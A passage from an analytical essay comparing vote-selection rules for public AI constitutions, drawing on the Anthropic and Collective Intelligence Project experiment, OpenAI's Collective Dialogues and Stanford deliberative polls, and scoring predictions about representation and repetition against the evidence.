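Proportional approval voting could have made a larger difference. A participant who already approves 80 selected statements adds only 1/81 to another statement's score, while one who approves 40 adds 1/41. So the votes of people who disliked much of the list would have counted about twice as much as those of people who liked nearly all of it. A controversial seed with 60% approval might have won a place if its supporters were mostly dissatisfied with the rest. Testing this would require estimating the missing votes, because the rule depends on how many selected statements each person approves. Huang and colleagues have published the anonymised votes, so researchers could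 try it.

### Repetition on the public list

Group-informed consensus did not prevent repetition. The researchers merged ten statements about bias and objectivity into four, and about a dozen on reliability and honesty into eight.

Huang and colleagues were unsure about removing duplicate statements. Keeping them would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, since ideas that many people submitted would have had more influence on training. They removed them partly because Polis shows each person only some of the statements, so people may repeat an idea without knowing it. They also feared that a long, repetitive constitution might not work well for training. Merging the 275 overlapping statements may have affected the final balance of principles more than switching to total approval would have.

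### What the trained models can show

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public list and another on Anthropic's own constitution, with the same settings, number of steps and other training data.

| Test | Public list | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
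| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The ratings are Elo scores, based on people's choices between two models' responses. A model with a 22-point lead wins about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues describe the difference in harmlessness as only just statistically significant, but their first account reported no significant difference.

The clearest advantage of the public model was lower social bias. It scored better than the other model in all nine categories of BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. The improvement was especially large for disability, which Huang and colleagues link to the public principle on accessibility. The public model was also more likely to answer factual questions that some people dispute. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained that the landings were real, while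 the other model declined to give a view.

The public model matched Americans' political opinions less closely than the other model did, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the public model refusing more often to give an opinion, probably because the public list asks for impartiality. It is reasonable for a list the public chose to have this effect if people want an AI system to be more neutral than they are.

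None of these results shows the effect of the selection rule, because the two constitutions differ in who wrote them, what they cover and how they phrase it, and only one came from a vote. A proper test would apply two rules to the same votes and train a model on each resulting list. With these votes, total approval and group-informed consensus would give such similar lists that the models would probably be hard to tell apart. The experiment would be worth running with votes on a more divisive subject.

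### Which rules other exercises used

Most public exercises that produce principles for AI have used rules that favour support across groups. Konya and colleagues used max-min agreement in their Collective Dialogues, and OpenAI, which funded them, reports that all their US guidelines had more than 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans. Two other teams in the same grant programme, Energize.AI and Recursive Public, also looked for proposals with support across polarized groups.

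OpenAI also describes a failure of majority voting in the Collective Dialogues. Every session included a few people who felt strongly that AI assistants should never refuse to answer certain questions. OpenAI says that because this group was small, majority voting produced outcomes its members strongly disagreed with.

Max-min agreement would protect people with this view only if they formed one of the groups in the calculation. Konya and colleagues used demographic groups, and people with this view could belong to any of them. A quota rule could give their principle a place on a long enough list, but that principle would directly contradict guidelines that restrict answers.

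The Collective Intelligence Project has kept the approach it used with Anthropic. Its *Community Models* describes a tool that lets any community write a constitution for an open-source model. Members propose principles and vote on them through Polis, with group-informed consensus in place of a simple majority. A small community with a real dispute would test group-informed consensus better than the US sample did.

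Deliberative polls measure what people think after learning about a subject and discussing it, so they don't need a rule for selecting a list of principles. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reports on a community forum about AI chatbots, in which people who had never used chatbots were initially much less willing than users to let chatbots be offensive. Gaps between the two groups generally narrowed after discussion, as both moved away from their original positions. If that is typical, discussing principles before voting on them would reduce the disagreement left when the selection rule is applied.

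Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* used the same method in October 2025, with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. They considered proposals in a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people, such as whom to hire, so the results concern regulation rather than chatbot behaviour.

| Exercise | Result | Selection rule |
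|---|---|---|
| Collective Dialogues | Guidelines for AI assistants | Max-min agreement |
| Anthropic and CIP | 75 principles for a chatbot | Group-informed consensus |
| Community Models | Constitutions for communities | Group-informed consensus |
| Fish and colleagues' chatbot pilot | Statements on adapting to users | Balanced justified representation |
| Stanford's deliberations | Opinions before and after discussion | None |

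Organisers chose cross-group rules before seeing the votes, usually to keep a majority from dominating. The Collective Dialogues and the experiment by Anthropic and CIP each produced results under only one rule. The popularity of cross-group rules is therefore not evidence that they work better.

### Scoring the predictions

The predictions have several parts, and the evidence for them is uneven.

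| Prediction | Score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Total approval has the highest average approval | True by definition | Revel's results suggest that its lead over justified representation is small |
| Total approval gives the most repetitive list | Supported, with doubts about the measure | It had more redundancy than the quota-based rules on short lists |
| Total approval mainly leaves smaller groups unrepresented | Untested | Hafid and colleagues report the median group, not each group |
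| Cross-group rules select statements acceptable to every group | Supported, partly by definition | Every principle in the public list had at least 72% approval in both groups |
| Cross-group rules leave out what matters most to one group | Weakly supported | Most of the controversial seeds are missing, but total approval might also have excluded them |
| Quota rules leave few people unrepresented | Supported for short lists on controversial questions | The US and British data agree |
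| Quota rules admit more statements that another group rejects | Untested | The consensus measure considers only the best opinion on each list |
| Fewer statements pass a fixed threshold as more groups gain a veto | Untested | Neither analysis varied the number of groups |

Real votes strongly support only the prediction about unrepresented participants. Three others are untested, and none has failed. The clearest contradiction is with the example of A and B, because in the protest data max-min agreement left fewer people unrepresented than total approval did.

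Researchers could test the untested predictions with existing data. Hafid and colleagues' data include political labels, so researchers could report how many participants in each of the five groups are unrepresented, and the lowest approval rate each selected opinion has in any group. To test the prediction about vetoes, they could divide the participants in Anthropic and CIP's experiment into three, four and then five opinion groups, and count how many statements have at least 85% approval in every group each time.
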